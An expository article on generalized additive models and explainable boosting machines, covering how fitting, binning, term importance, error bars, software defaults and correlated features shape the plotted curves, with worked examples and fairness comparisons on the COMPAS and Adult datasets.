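# Generalized additive models and explainable boosting machines: how interactions, binning and monotonicity constraints affect interpretability

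## Additive models and what can be read from them

A generalized additive model (GAM) makes a prediction by adding up one number for each input feature. Each number comes from a function of that feature alone, which an analyst can draw as a curve. A GAM for the risk of dying in hospital has one curve for age, another for blood pressure and so on, and the whole model fits on a few pages of plots. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM whose curves come from many small decision trees, usually with a few extra terms for pairs of features. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) presents the first implementation, released as part of Microsoft's open-source library of the same name.

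Both kinds of model appeal to people in medicine, finance and criminal justice, who may have to check or defend what a model does. How much they can check from the plots depends on the analyst's choices of which pairs of features to include, how finely to divide each feature, and whether to force a curve to only rise or only fall.

### From slopes to curves

A linear model predicts the expected value of an outcome, written E[y], as an intercept plus a slope times each feature: $E[y] = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_px_p$. Ten more years of age then add the same amount at 30 as at 80, which is easy to read and often wrong. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, replaced each product of slope and feature with a function whose shape the data determine:

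$$g(E[y]) = b_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

Later authors often cite Hastie and Tibshirani's 1990 book, which developed the idea. The right-hand side is the model's score. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (Lou, Caruana and Gehrke, 2012) calls each $f_j$ a shape function. The link function $g$ turns the expected outcome into a score.

One of the first test cases used data on 306 patients who had breast cancer surgery. Hastie and Tibshirani predicted five-year survival from age, year of operation and number of cancerous lymph nodes. They measured fit by deviance, a measure of misfit that suits yes-or-no outcomes. Replacing straight lines with curves raised the share of deviance explained from 7% to 13%, but it also raised the number of effective parameters from four to about eight or nine.

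An additive model sums a separate curve for each feature instead of estimating a single free surface over all the features together. The obvious way to estimate such a surface is to average the outcomes of similar patients, but with many features, hardly any two patients are similar in all of them. To estimate a single curve, patients need to be similar in only one feature. The additive form can be wrong, for example if the effect of age depends on blood pressure, but Hastie and Tibshirani hoped that this error would usually be smaller than the error of a surface estimated from dissimilar patients.

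Smooth curves also avoid the shapes that a formula imposes. In 157 records of heart transplants, a quadratic term for age made the risk first fall and then rise, because a parabola has a turning point. The smooth curve was roughly flat until age 45 and then rose steeply. There were too few records to choose between the two by goodness of fit.

### Scores, log-odds and centring

When the outcome is a number, such as the strength of a block of concrete, the link function usually changes nothing and the score is the prediction. With a yes-or-no outcome the model has to produce a probability p between 0 and 1, while a sum of curves can come to any number at all. The usual link is therefore the logit, which makes the score the log-odds:

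$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{score}}}$$

A score of 0 corresponds to even odds. Hastie and Tibshirani also justified the logit on the grounds that a population's baseline risk enters only as a constant on this scale. If the same disease is twice as common in another region and nothing else differs, the intercept changes and the curves stay the same.

Adding 5 to every point of the age curve and subtracting 5 from every point of the blood pressure curve changes no predictions. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, treat this as the most obvious of several ways in which different curves can yield the same predictions. Centring removes this ambiguity by requiring each curve to average zero over the data. The Python package *dnamite* (Van Ness and Udell, 2025), which builds the curves from neural networks,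 subtracts each curve's training-data mean after fitting and adds it to the intercept. The intercept is then the average score in the training data. A height of +0.8 on the age curve means that age contributes 0.8 more than it does on average in that sample, not 0.8 more than in a healthy person. A sample of older patients would shift the whole curve down without changing its shape.

In an invented example, the intercept is −2.0, and one patient's values give +0.8 on the age curve and +0.4 on the blood pressure curve. The score is −2.0 + 0.8 + 0.4 = −0.8, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^0.8), or 0.31. InterpretML's documentation page *Explainable Boosting Machine* describes each function as a lookup table, which gives the number to add for a feature's value.

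Equal steps in the score are unequal steps in the probability:

| Score | Probability | Rise from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.029 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.072 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.150 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.150 |

A one-unit rise in a curve therefore changes the probability a lot for a patient near even odds and very little for one whose risk is tiny. There is also no single number of percentage points due to age, because the number depends on the order in which the features are added. If the invented patient starts at the intercept, with a probability of 0.12, adding age first raises the probability by 11 points. Adding age after blood pressure raises it by 14 points. In either order, age adds 0.8 to the score and multiplies the odds by about 2.2, whatever the values of the other features.

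Each curve's height depends on one feature. As *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) explains, the model only adds these heights, so each height is that feature's contribution to the score. A reader can therefore interpret the curves one at a time. For example, going from 50 to 70 years of age changes the score by $f(70) - f(50)$ for every patient. This no longer holds if age also appears in a pair term, which is a function of two features jointly, because the age curve then shows only part of age's contribution.

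### Smooth curves and staircases

The formula leaves open what the curves consist of. In the older tradition they are splines: smooth curves that add up many simple overlapping bumps, each with its own weight. With enough bumps a spline can pass through every data point, noise included. Simpson (2025), in *Method*, a guide to GAMs for animal scientists, describes the usual defence, a penalty on "wiggliness":

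$$\lambda \int f''(x)^2\,dx$$

The second derivative $f''$ measures how sharply the curve bends at each point, and squaring it makes upward and downward bends count equally. Fitting finds weights that keep the curve close to the data and this penalty low. The curve follows individual points when λ is near zero and becomes a straight line when λ is very large. Under the original procedure, the analyst had to set each curve's flexibility in advance, which many statisticians thought too subjective for anything beyond exploration. Current software chooses λ from the data.

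A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether age exceeds 62, and assigns one constant to each final group, or leaf. If every test concerns the same feature, a plot of the tree's output against that feature is a staircase. Boosting builds trees in sequence and fits each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones. Bagging trains many trees on random samples of the data and averages them, which makes the result less dependent on any one sample. Adding or averaging trees that all use the same single feature produces another staircase, with more and smaller steps. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) notes that programs usually divide each continuous feature into intervals, called bins, before fitting the trees, and the function is constant within each bin.

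In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) show how the choice between a spline and an EBM can affect the resulting curve. They fitted several kinds of GAM to 24,508 intensive-care records to predict death. One feature measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood, and the EBM's curve for it drops sharply at a value of 332. Staff seldom take this measurement in healthier patients, and the missing values had been filled in with the average, 332, so many low-risk patients have exactly that value. The spline could not bend sharply enough to show the drop, so its curve was distorted from 300 to 600 and underestimated the risk of patients in that range.

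The same researchers then kept the real features but generated artificial outcomes from a spline model, so that the true curves were smooth. This time the error came from the trees, as the EBM's blood pressure curve still had an abrupt jump at 225. The smoothness or jumps in a plot may therefore come from the type of model rather than from the process that generated the data.

Studies compare such models using a few standard measures of accuracy. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, in the outcome's units. R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions account for. For classification, the error rate is the share of cases the model misclassifies, and AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a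 randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Lou and colleagues measured RMSE or error rate on eleven real datasets and scaled the errors so that a spline GAM scored 1.00. Linear and logistic regression averaged 1.45, and the best tree-based GAM averaged 0.95. Allowing curved feature effects instead of straight lines therefore reduced error far more than changing the type of curve.

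### Five meanings of "interpretable"

Zhang and colleagues argue for restraint in calling additive models interpretable, and they borrow a warning from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton that interpretability "is not a monolithic concept". For GAMs and EBMs it helps to separate five questions:

1. Exactness: does the plot show exactly what the model computes?
2. Uniqueness: is it the only plot that describes this model?
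3. Fidelity: does it reflect real patterns in the data?
4. Effort: how hard is it to read?
5. Agreement: does it fit what people in the field already know?

Additivity alone guarantees only that the graphs of a GAM are "an exact description" of how it computes a prediction, as *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) puts it. For a model with no readable structure, analysts rely on post-hoc methods, which probe the trained model from outside and summarise its behaviour. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested four such methods. They turned each method's output into one curve per feature, added the curves as a reader of the plots would, and measured how well the sum reproduced the model's predictions on unseen data. Which method did best depended on whether the features were correlated. Adding a GAM's curves reproduces every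 score without error, because the model computes its scores the same way.

In a GAM without pair terms, the centred curves are unique if any value of one feature can occur with any values of the others. Varying age while holding the other features fixed then traces out the age curve up to a constant, which centring settles. When features depend on one another, as Hastie and Tibshirani warned, more than one set of curves can represent the same fit. In the extreme case, where two features are identical in the data, a model can base its prediction on either, and the data give no reason to prefer one. Pair terms add another ambiguity, because part of an age effect can sit in either the age curve or a term for age and blood pressure.

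Fidelity, which Chang and colleagues call data fidelity, is how well a model's curves match the real patterns behind the data. Lou and colleagues generated 10,000 points from a sum of six known functions plus noise, among them a straight line, a parabola and a sine wave, and an additive model recovered the contribution of each. With real data, the true contributions are unknown. Chang and colleagues found that a GAM can predict accurately and still get the patterns wrong, and that this is especially true of splines when the true curves jump. Even a faithful curve may mislead a reader who wants to know causes. The drop at 332 is really in the hospital's data, but it comes from the way someone filled in missing values.

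Experiments can measure how much effort it takes to read a shape plot. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, had 57 participants rate the mental effort of reading 144 shape plots on a scale from 1 to 9. The best predictor was the number of kinks, meaning local peaks and troughs. Its logarithm explained 86.4% of the variance in the average ratings. Their formula gives a rating of 3.9 for a curve with 4 kinks and 7.1 for one with 50, so the first few kinks add the most effort. The participants had all passed a test in reading line graphs, and they judged curves without any context, so the formula doesn't include the effort of keeping thirty curves in mind at once.

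Readers also differ in what they find helpful. Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, trained 92 EBMs to predict demand for rental bicycles. They varied the maximum number of bins (8, 16 or 256), the number of pair terms (one to three), the monotonicity constraints (which force a curve to go only up or only down) and the features left out. All 92 models reached an R² of at least 0.83, but their plots ranged from a few broad steps to dense jagged lines. The researchers then matched 53 people with management experience to models based on each person's ratings, which resulted in 44 different configurations. The matched participants drew no better insights from their plots than 55 others who got a model at random. Most of the insights only described the plots, so the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

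Making a model agree with domain knowledge can make it less faithful to the data. In the intensive-care data of Chang and colleagues, the predicted risk of death dips near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, where a physician would expect it to keep rising. The researchers suggest that this is probably because doctors act at round-number thresholds, so patients just above a threshold get more aggressive care. Forcing the curve to rise would match physiology but remove the evidence of this treatment effect. If the dips are left in, the model rates some patients as safer for having higher blood pressure, which is harmless when forecasting deaths under current care but dangerous when deciding whom to treat.

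## How an explainable boosting machine is fitted

The fitting program builds an EBM's curves through thousands of very small corrections. It starts with every curve flat at zero, then slightly adjusts one feature's curve to account for a pattern in the remaining errors, and moves on to the next feature. Lou and colleagues described the basic procedure, now called cyclic boosting, in 2012.

### One feature at a time

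InterpretML fits a model to a numerical outcome in the following main steps. The settings are the regression defaults from *Hyperparameters*, its page of tuning advice.

1. Divide the range of each feature into bins, at most 1,024 of them.
2. Set the intercept to the average outcome and every shape function to zero.
3. Calculate each case's residual, which is its outcome minus the current prediction.
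4. Fit a tree with two leaves to the residuals, using only the first feature.
5. Multiply the tree's output by the learning rate, 0.04, and add the result to that feature's shape function.
6. Recalculate the residuals and repeat steps 4 and 5 with the next feature. A pass through all the features is one round.
7. After each round, measure the error on validation data, a random 15% of cases kept out of the fitting. Stop after 100 rounds without an improvement.
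8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 with other random splits of the data until there are 14 models, called outer bags, and average their shape functions.

The algorithm fits pair terms in a similar way after it finishes the main effects. Releases since February 2024 depart from the strict rotation in step 6, and this can change the plots.

A tree with two leaves makes a single cut, and the program tries every boundary between neighbouring bins. Suppose a cut leaves $n_L$ cases on the left with residuals that sum to $S_L$, and $n_R$ cases on the right with residuals that sum to $S_R$. Moving each side by its average residual would reduce the total squared error by

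$$\frac{S_L^2}{n_L} + \frac{S_R^2}{n_R}$$

and the program picks the cut for which this is largest. It needs only the totals for each bin, so the search is fast.

With a yes-or-no outcome, the residual is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability p. The trees change the log-odds, so the algorithm of Lou and colleagues divides the sum of the residuals in each leaf by the sum of p(1 − p). If a leaf holds 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% each, and 30 of them died, the residuals sum to 30 − 20 = 10 and the divisor is 100 × 0.16 = 16. The full correction is 10/16 = 0.625, but at the default learning rate for classification, 0.015, the program adds about 0.009 to the curve.

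Ordinary boosting also fits small corrections to the residuals, but a single tree may split on age and then on blood pressure. Restricting each tree to one feature keeps the model additive. It also slows training, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge, because the model needs more trees.

The low learning rate is also meant to make the order of the features unimportant. If two features carry some of the same information and the first feature's tree makes its full correction, everything the two have in common is attributed to the first feature. With a rate of 0.04, the tree makes only 4% of that correction, and the second feature's tree is then fitted to almost the same residuals.

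Backfitting, an older method, discards a feature's whole curve and relearns it from the residuals of all the other curves, instead of adjusting it in small steps. Each tree must therefore be large enough to capture the entire curve, whereas boosting can build a complicated curve from trees with two to four leaves. Lou and colleagues got their best results from boosting with small trees. At each step they averaged 100 trees trained on different random samples, a technique now called inner bagging. InterpretML leaves inner bagging off by default because 20 inner bags would make fitting about 20 times slower.

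### A worked example with four cells

This example has two features, A and B, that can each be 0 or 1. The four combinations are equally common and have outcomes y of 0, 2, 2 and 6. The average outcome, 2.5, becomes the intercept. The learning rate is 0.5 to keep the arithmetic short.

| A | B | y | Residual at the start | Residual after one round | Residual after many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
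| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | +3.5 | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The first tree splits on A. Where A is 0, the residuals are −2.5 and −0.5, which average −1.5. Where A is 1, they average +1.5. Half of each average is added to A's shape function, so A's first update is −0.75 for 0 and +0.75 for 1. This update averages to zero within each value of B, so the tree for B produces the same averages, and B's first update is also −0.75 for 0 and +0.75 for 1.

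In the second round the average residuals are half as large, so the updates are ±0.375 and the effects reach ±1.125. After m rounds each effect is ±1.5(1 − 0.5^m), which approaches ±1.5. If early stopping based on validation data ended the fitting after three rounds, the plots would show effects of about ±1.31. Early stopping protects against fitting noise, but it can leave the curves a little too flat.

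The finished model predicts −0.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 5.5. Its mean squared error is 0.25, down from 4.75 at the start. No further round can reduce the error, because the residuals average zero in each of the four groups that a tree could form. Where A is 0, for example, they are +0.5 and −0.5. The residuals form a pure interaction, which only a pair term could capture.

In A's plot, the prediction rises by 3 when A goes from 0 to 1. In the data, the same change raises y by 2 when B is 0 and by 4 when B is 1. The plot describes the model exactly and shows the correct average effect, but the effect is not 3 in any individual case.

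### From thousands of trees to one table

Suppose age has three bins. One tree cuts after the first bin and contributes −0.02, +0.01 and +0.01 to the three bins. Another cuts after the second and contributes −0.01, −0.01 and +0.02. Their sums are −0.03, 0 and +0.03, so the program can store these three numbers and discard both trees. Further trees on age and the averaging over outer bags only change the three numbers.

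A model with ten features that runs for 2,000 cyclic rounds in each of 14 outer bags grows 280,000 trees. The 28,000 trees for each feature can be combined into one list of at most 1,024 numbers, plus entries for missing and unrecognised values. Trees that mix features can't be reduced to such short lists, because a table covering all ten features, with 1,024 bins each, would need about 10^30 entries.

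InterpretML's *EBM Internals* shows the tables for a toy dataset of three rows, each with a country and a number. The outcomes are 450 for Peru and 7.0, 550 for Fiji and 8.0, and 350 for Peru and 9.0. The intercept is 450, and the fitted tables are:

| Feature | Bin | Amount to add |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Fiji | +84.55 |
| Country | Peru | −42.28 |
| Number | below 7.5 | +42.28 |
| Number | 7.5 to just under 8.5 | +15.45 |
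| Number | 8.5 and above | −57.72 |

For Fiji and 8.0, the prediction is 450 + 84.55 + 15.45 = 550. The software draws its plots from these same stored numbers, so the plots are exact.

The toy data also show that exact contributions are not necessarily the only ones consistent with the data. Fiji and 8.0 occur only together, so the data determine that they add a total of 100 to the intercept, but not how much each adds. The split into 84.55 and 15.45 comes from the fitting procedure.

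The outermost bins have no outer limit, so a value of 7,000 would get the same −57.72 as 9.0. Missing values have their own bin, so an analyst need not replace them with an average. Replacing them that way caused the sudden drop in the intensive-care data.

### Term importance

An EBM has a curve for every feature it receives, whereas an ordinary boosted model can ignore a useless feature. In *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package*, Greenwell fitted a default EBM to data on 5,822 insurance customers with 85 features. The model had 162 terms, including 77 pair terms. Few readers will study 162 plots, so the software ranks the terms by importance.

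The default measure is the average size of a term's contribution over the training data, ignoring its sign:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |f_j(x_{ij})|$$

In the four-cell example A always adds or subtracts 1.5, so its importance is 1.5. An alternative called min_max takes the highest point of the plot minus the lowest, which for A is 3. InterpretML's *Group Importances* compares the two measures on a dataset about the progression of diabetes:

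| Term | Average contribution | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 17.3 | 99.2 |
| s5 (a blood measurement) | 17.1 | 63.6 |
| Blood pressure | 11.4 | 70.3 |
| Sex | 10.4 | 20.8 |
| s3 (a blood measurement) | 7.3 | 53.1 |

Body mass index and s5 have almost the same average contribution but very different ranges. Sex ranks fourth by average contribution but seventh by range, because its effect is moderate for every patient. A feature with a very large effect on a few patients ranks higher by range than by average contribution, so a reader looking for such effects would miss them in the default ranking, which uses the average.

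The importance of a group of features can be lower than the sum of their individual importances. In a model that predicts whether people earn a high income, the importances of marital status, relationship, race, gender and native country sum to 1.57, but their importance as a group is 1.28. InterpretML adds the five contributions for each person before dropping the sign, so some positive and negative contributions cancel.

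The ranking also depends on the fitting options. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, tuned an EBM on the same income data for both a high AUC and a small difference between the sexes in the share of people predicted to earn a high income. The importance of sex fell from 0.44 to 0.14, moving it from fourth place to tenth, while AUC went from 0.929 to 0.928. They interpret this as a reduced reliance on sex. The model does rely less on the sex term, but the data also include a relationship feature with the categories "husband" and "wife", which could supply the same information.

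### Outer bags and error bars

Each outer bag is a complete model with its own random split into training and validation cases. Averaging the bags makes the curves smoother. According to InterpretML, each model can be allowed to overfit slightly, because the averaging removes much of the resulting noise. In 2019, Nori and colleagues recommended 100 outer bags for the best results, but current guidance is that using more than 14 brings no observable benefit.

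The software also uses the bags to calculate error bars. For each bin, it calculates the standard deviation of the 14 scores and draws it as a grey band around the curve. In a reply to a user, the developer Paul Koch confirmed that the error bars come from the bags and added that they are no longer representative once someone edits the curve.

The same spread also measures the uncertainty of a whole prediction. For the first customer in Greenwell's test data, the score is −3.42 with a standard error of 0.12. Scores two standard errors below and above this correspond to probabilities of 2.5% and 4.0%.

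A narrow grey band shows that the curve barely depends on which 15% of the cases the program holds out. It is not evidence that a new dataset would give nearly the same curve, because any two bags share most of their cases. For a simple average, the standard deviation across random 85% subsamples is only 0.42 times the usual standard error, which is the spread to expect across fresh samples. The factor for a boosted curve will be different, but the band is still likely to be too narrow as a guide to how much the curve would change with new data.

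The software uses the same random seed every time unless the analyst changes it, so identical plots from two runs are not evidence of stability.

### Intervals with a statistical basis

Statisticians have long known how to calculate confidence intervals for spline GAMs, but they had no comparable theory for EBMs. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, obtained one by changing the algorithm. Their version keeps a running average of the trees instead of adding them up:

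$$f_b = \frac{b-1}{b}\,f_{b-1} + \frac{\lambda}{b}\,t_b$$

Here $t_b$ is the tree from round b and λ is the learning rate. As the rounds continue, the average converges to a limit with an explicit formula, a weighted sum of the observed outcomes. The variance of this sum is easy to calculate, and the sum is approximately normally distributed for large samples, so standard intervals apply.

The limit is too small by a known factor. In the four-cell example with λ = 0.5, the effects of A and B would settle at ±0.5 instead of ±1.5, and multiplying by (1 + λ)/λ = 3 corrects them. A second version avoids this rescaling by ignoring a feature's own earlier trees when calculating the residuals for that feature.

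Fang and colleagues derive intervals for the height of each shape function at each value, which is what a reader of the plots needs. They also derive intervals for the average outcome of cases with given features, for a single new outcome, and for the prediction that a model trained on a fresh dataset would make. Because the calculation uses bins instead of individual cases, its running time does not grow with the size of the dataset.

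The theory rests on several assumptions:

- The true relationship is a sum of single-feature curves plus random noise with constant variance.
- The true curves have a limited steepness, so they contain no jumps.
- The data leave no empty regions within the range of the features.
- The positions of a tree's cuts are independent of the outcomes that determine its leaf values. An analyst can arrange this by using separate data for the two.
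- The features do not overlap too much. The simplest version needs them to be close to independent or a very low learning rate, while the second version only rules out features whose trees would smooth the data in nearly the same way.

Many real EBMs fall outside these conditions. The theory does not yet cover yes-or-no outcomes, or pair terms that share a feature with another term. The intervals also apply only to the modified algorithm, not to models from InterpretML. The researchers report that their methods tend to work even when some assumptions fail, and one of the curves in their simulations contains a jump.

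Under these assumptions, the squared error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/3}$, where $n$ is the number of cases, so eight times as much data cuts it to a quarter. No method can achieve a faster rate for such curves. For an earlier method that fits a single unrestricted surface over all the features, the corresponding theory implies that the same increase in data cuts the error by only about 17% with ten features.

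The simulations used 1,000 cases. The comparison intervals came from refitting an ordinary EBM to 250 bootstrap samples (random samples drawn with replacement) and measuring the spread of the results. Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, should be 95%.

| Features | Method | Coverage | Average width | RMSE | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Bootstrapped EBM | 29.0% | 0.39 | 0.51 | 26.4 |
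| 5 | Second version | 95.1% | 2.61 | 0.66 | 3.0 |
| 20 | Bootstrapped EBM | 51.1% | 0.80 | 0.58 | 43.1 |
| 20 | Second version | 94.8% | 3.90 | 1.00 | 11.6 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that the bootstrap intervals are far too narrow, but the comparison may be unfair. The EBM's error hardly rises between 5 and 20 features, which suggests that most of it is noise in the outcomes, and that coverage was also measured against noisy outcomes. Intervals that reflect only the variation of the fitted model would inevitably cover too few of those outcomes. The coverage figures also apply to whole predictions, so they do not measure how often the band around a single curve contains the true curve.

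The loss of accuracy is clearer. With 20 features, the new method's error was over 70% larger than the EBM's. On real datasets with 95 to 127 features, its coverage was close to 95%, and its error was similar to the EBM's on three out of four. On the fourth, a set of Dota 2 video game results, its reported RMSE was 0.142, compared with 0.013 for the EBM, although fitting took 29 seconds instead of more than an hour.

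### Defaults that have changed the plots

InterpretML's overview of the algorithm still describes a strict rotation through the features, but this has not been the software's default since version 0.5.1, released on 8 February 2024. According to a notice at the top of *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the reference page for regression models, the newer method can improve accuracy but may change the learned graphs.

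One change is greedy boosting, in which the program updates whichever feature would reduce the error most instead of taking the features in turn. The default setting, greedy_ratio = 10, gives ten greedy steps for every cyclic one. Under another default, cyclic passes after the early rounds only update the program's estimates of how much each feature would help, and leave the curves unchanged. Departing from strict rotation matters most for correlated features, because the rotation was meant to share the credit between them.

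The other change is a set of smoothing rounds at the start of fitting, in which the program cuts each feature at random points instead of the best ones and strongly restricts how far the curve can move. The default is 500 rounds for regression and 75 for classification. Random cuts are spread along the whole range and add up to a gradual slope, whereas the best cuts tend to cluster where the noise is largest. The program then returns to the best cuts, which can fit any sharp jumps that remain.

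InterpretML's *Smoothing EBMs* demonstrates the method on 50,000 artificial cases. The fitted plots recovered the functions used to generate the data, which included a cosine, a square wave and a sawtooth. But the demonstration used 5,000 smoothing rounds and an additional penalty, so plots from a model with default settings might look rougher.

Plots from before and after February 2024 are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same data. Chang and colleagues published their intensive-care curves in 2020, so the jump at a blood pressure of 225 might look different in a current EBM. InterpretML's advice for approximating the old behaviour is to set greedy_ratio to 0. Smoothing has a separate setting, smoothing_rounds, which an analyst can also set to 0.

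The default settings have changed repeatedly. InterpretML's *Releases* records that greedy boosting and smoothing were added as options in May 2023, and that the maximum number of rounds rose from 5,000 to 25,000 in March 2024. NewReleases' *github interpretml/interpret v0.6.5* (2024) lists another change of defaults in October 2024. Later entries in InterpretML's *Releases* show that in 2025 the number of outer bags became 14, the maximum number of rounds doubled, and the default number of pair terms increased.

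The online copy of the reference page still lists older values than the tuning page:

| Setting for regression | Recommended in 2019 | Reference page | Tuning page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Outer bags | 100 | 16 | 14 |
| Inner bags | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum rounds | 5,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Pair terms per feature | – | 0.9 | 5 |

The last row matters most to a reader. With 20 features, the older default adds 18 pair terms and the newer one adds 100, so an analyst who relies on the reference page could expect 38 plots and get 120.

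piwheels lists versions of *interpret-core* up to 0.7.8, from March 2026. Checking the installed software is safer than relying on either web page. A fitted EBM displays the settings it used when shown in a notebook, and an analyst can publish those settings and the version number with the plots.

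## Why equally accurate additive models can draw different curves

Fitting settings such as the choice between cyclic and greedy boosting matter most when features carry overlapping information. Suppose a dataset lists each person's height twice, in centimetres and in inches. A model can attribute the effect of height to either column or divide it between them in any proportion, and its predictions stay the same. The same thing happens whenever a function $h_1$ of one feature equals a function $h_2$ of another. For any number Δ,

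$$f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) = [f_1(x_1) + \Delta h_1(x_1)] + [f_2(x_2) - \Delta h_2(x_2)]$$

Both sides give every case the same score, but the curves differ. Zhang and colleagues point out that centring doesn't remove this ambiguity. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are only approximately equal, the predictions change slightly with Δ. One division of the credit then fits the data better than the others, but perhaps by so little that the resulting division depends on the fitting method.

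### One effect, two features

When two columns are identical, cyclic boosting splits their effect between them in proportions that depend on the learning rate λ. In each round, the first column's tree corrects a share λ of the error, and the second column's tree corrects a share λ of what remains. Over many rounds, the first column receives 1/(2 − λ) of the effect and the second receives (1 − λ)/(2 − λ), or 51% and 49% at the default rate of 0.04.

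Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, tested this on a million artificial cases with a feature and an exact copy of it. The EBM's curve for each feature showed half of the effect. The paper describes the even split as a design choice and notes that some other GAM methods are designed to assign the whole effect to one feature.

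Near copies are more common in practice. In an invented example, feature A is −1 or +1 equally often, the outcome equals A, and feature B agrees with A in 95% of cases. With a learning rate of 0.04, the results are:

| Method | Size of A's effect | Size of B's effect | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic, 150 trees | 0.64 | 0.36 | 2.6% |
| Cyclic, 1,500 trees | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01% |
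| Greedy, 150 trees | 1.00 | 0 | below 0.01% |

The greedy method picks A every time because a split on A always removes more error than a split on B. Cyclic boosting quickly makes the sum of the two curves accurate, but it needs many more rounds to shift the effect from B's curve to A's. If the outcomes are noisy, the remaining improvement may be too small to show up in the validation data, so fitting stops while B still has a sizeable effect. Greedy boosting correctly attributes the effect to A in this example, but in a small sample B might fit better by chance, and greedy boosting would then favour B.

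In *Some hyperparameter questions* on GitHub, an InterpretML developer explains that the default now mixes cyclic and greedy boosting because purely cyclic boosting tended to overfit some features and underfit others. The greedy steps use slightly outdated estimates of how much each feature would help. This implies that two identical features still take turns being updated, because updating one leaves the other's stored estimate at its old, higher value. The developer's argument for using old estimates assumes that correlations "aren't too bad", so it is weakest for strongly correlated features, where the division of credit is most uncertain.

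### Nine algorithms, ten datasets

Chang and colleagues made the first comparison of GAM algorithms to focus on what their curves show and how this affects fairness. They fitted nine kinds of GAM to ten classification datasets, which ranged in size from 457 heart patients to 284,807 card transactions. The models included a purely cyclic EBM without pair terms, a greedy version of it, and GAMs built with splines, the boosting library XGBoost and FLAM, which fits step functions and penalises each jump.

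The COMPAS dataset covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and is named after a risk score that earlier research suggested may be racially biased. The models predicted reoffending from six features, and the main algorithms had almost the same AUC: 0.745 for the greedy EBM, 0.743 for the cyclic EBM and the spline, and 0.742 for FLAM. But the greedy EBM's plot showed almost no effect of race, while the spline's showed a strong one. FLAM's curve for length of stay was flat, while the spline's rose steeply.

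The greedy model's predictions may still vary with race even though its plot for race is flat, because other features can carry the same information, as with sex in the income model. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no easy way to tell which model is closer to the causal truth. They prefer the cyclic EBM for audits because it spreads credit over more features, which makes a possible bias more likely to show.

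They also argue that models relying on few features predict less well for minorities. Their measure is cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the predicted probability of what actually happened. Percentages in this table are changes relative to the cyclic EBM:

| COMPAS group | People | Cyclic EBM | Greedy EBM | Cyclic EBM without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,172 | 0.586 | +0.49% | +0.10% |
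| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | +0.72% | +0.06% |
| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | −0.02% | −0.01% |
| Other | 343 | 0.542 | +1.45% | +0.31% |
| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | +6.48% | +6.08% |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | −2.26% | +1.39% |

The 6% figure for Asian defendants is weak evidence. The loss rose from 0.470 to 0.500, a total of 0.93 over 31 people. A single defendant could account for nearly all of that if the predicted probability of their actual outcome fell from 50% to 20%. The greedy model did better among the 11 Native American defendants. Chang and colleagues suspect this is because it gave little weight to sex, since removing sex from the cyclic model lowered that group's loss by 5.3%, but chance is an equally good explanation with so few people.

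The Adult dataset, 32,561 US census records used to predict high incomes, has larger groups. The greedy model's loss was 5.3% higher overall, 7.1% higher for the 311 people in the American Indian and Eskimo category and 19% higher for the 271 people in the category "Other". Because the greedy model was worse for every group, its effect on minorities is hard to separate from its lower overall accuracy. Removing a feature from the cyclic model is a cleaner test. Removing race raised the loss by 5.6% for the American Indian and Eskimo category but only 1.0% for "Other". The result for sex is the most reliable because the groups are so large. Removing that feature raised the loss by 5.8% for the 10,771 women and 1.5% for the 21,790 men.

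### Sparsity and fidelity

Chang and colleagues measured how many features a model relies on by removing all its terms and adding them back one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduced the error. They scaled the error so that it was 100 with no terms and 0 with all of them, then averaged it over the steps. This average, called "feature density", is near 0 if a few features account for almost all of the reduction in error and near 50 if the reduction is spread evenly across features. A model with low density is feature-sparse.

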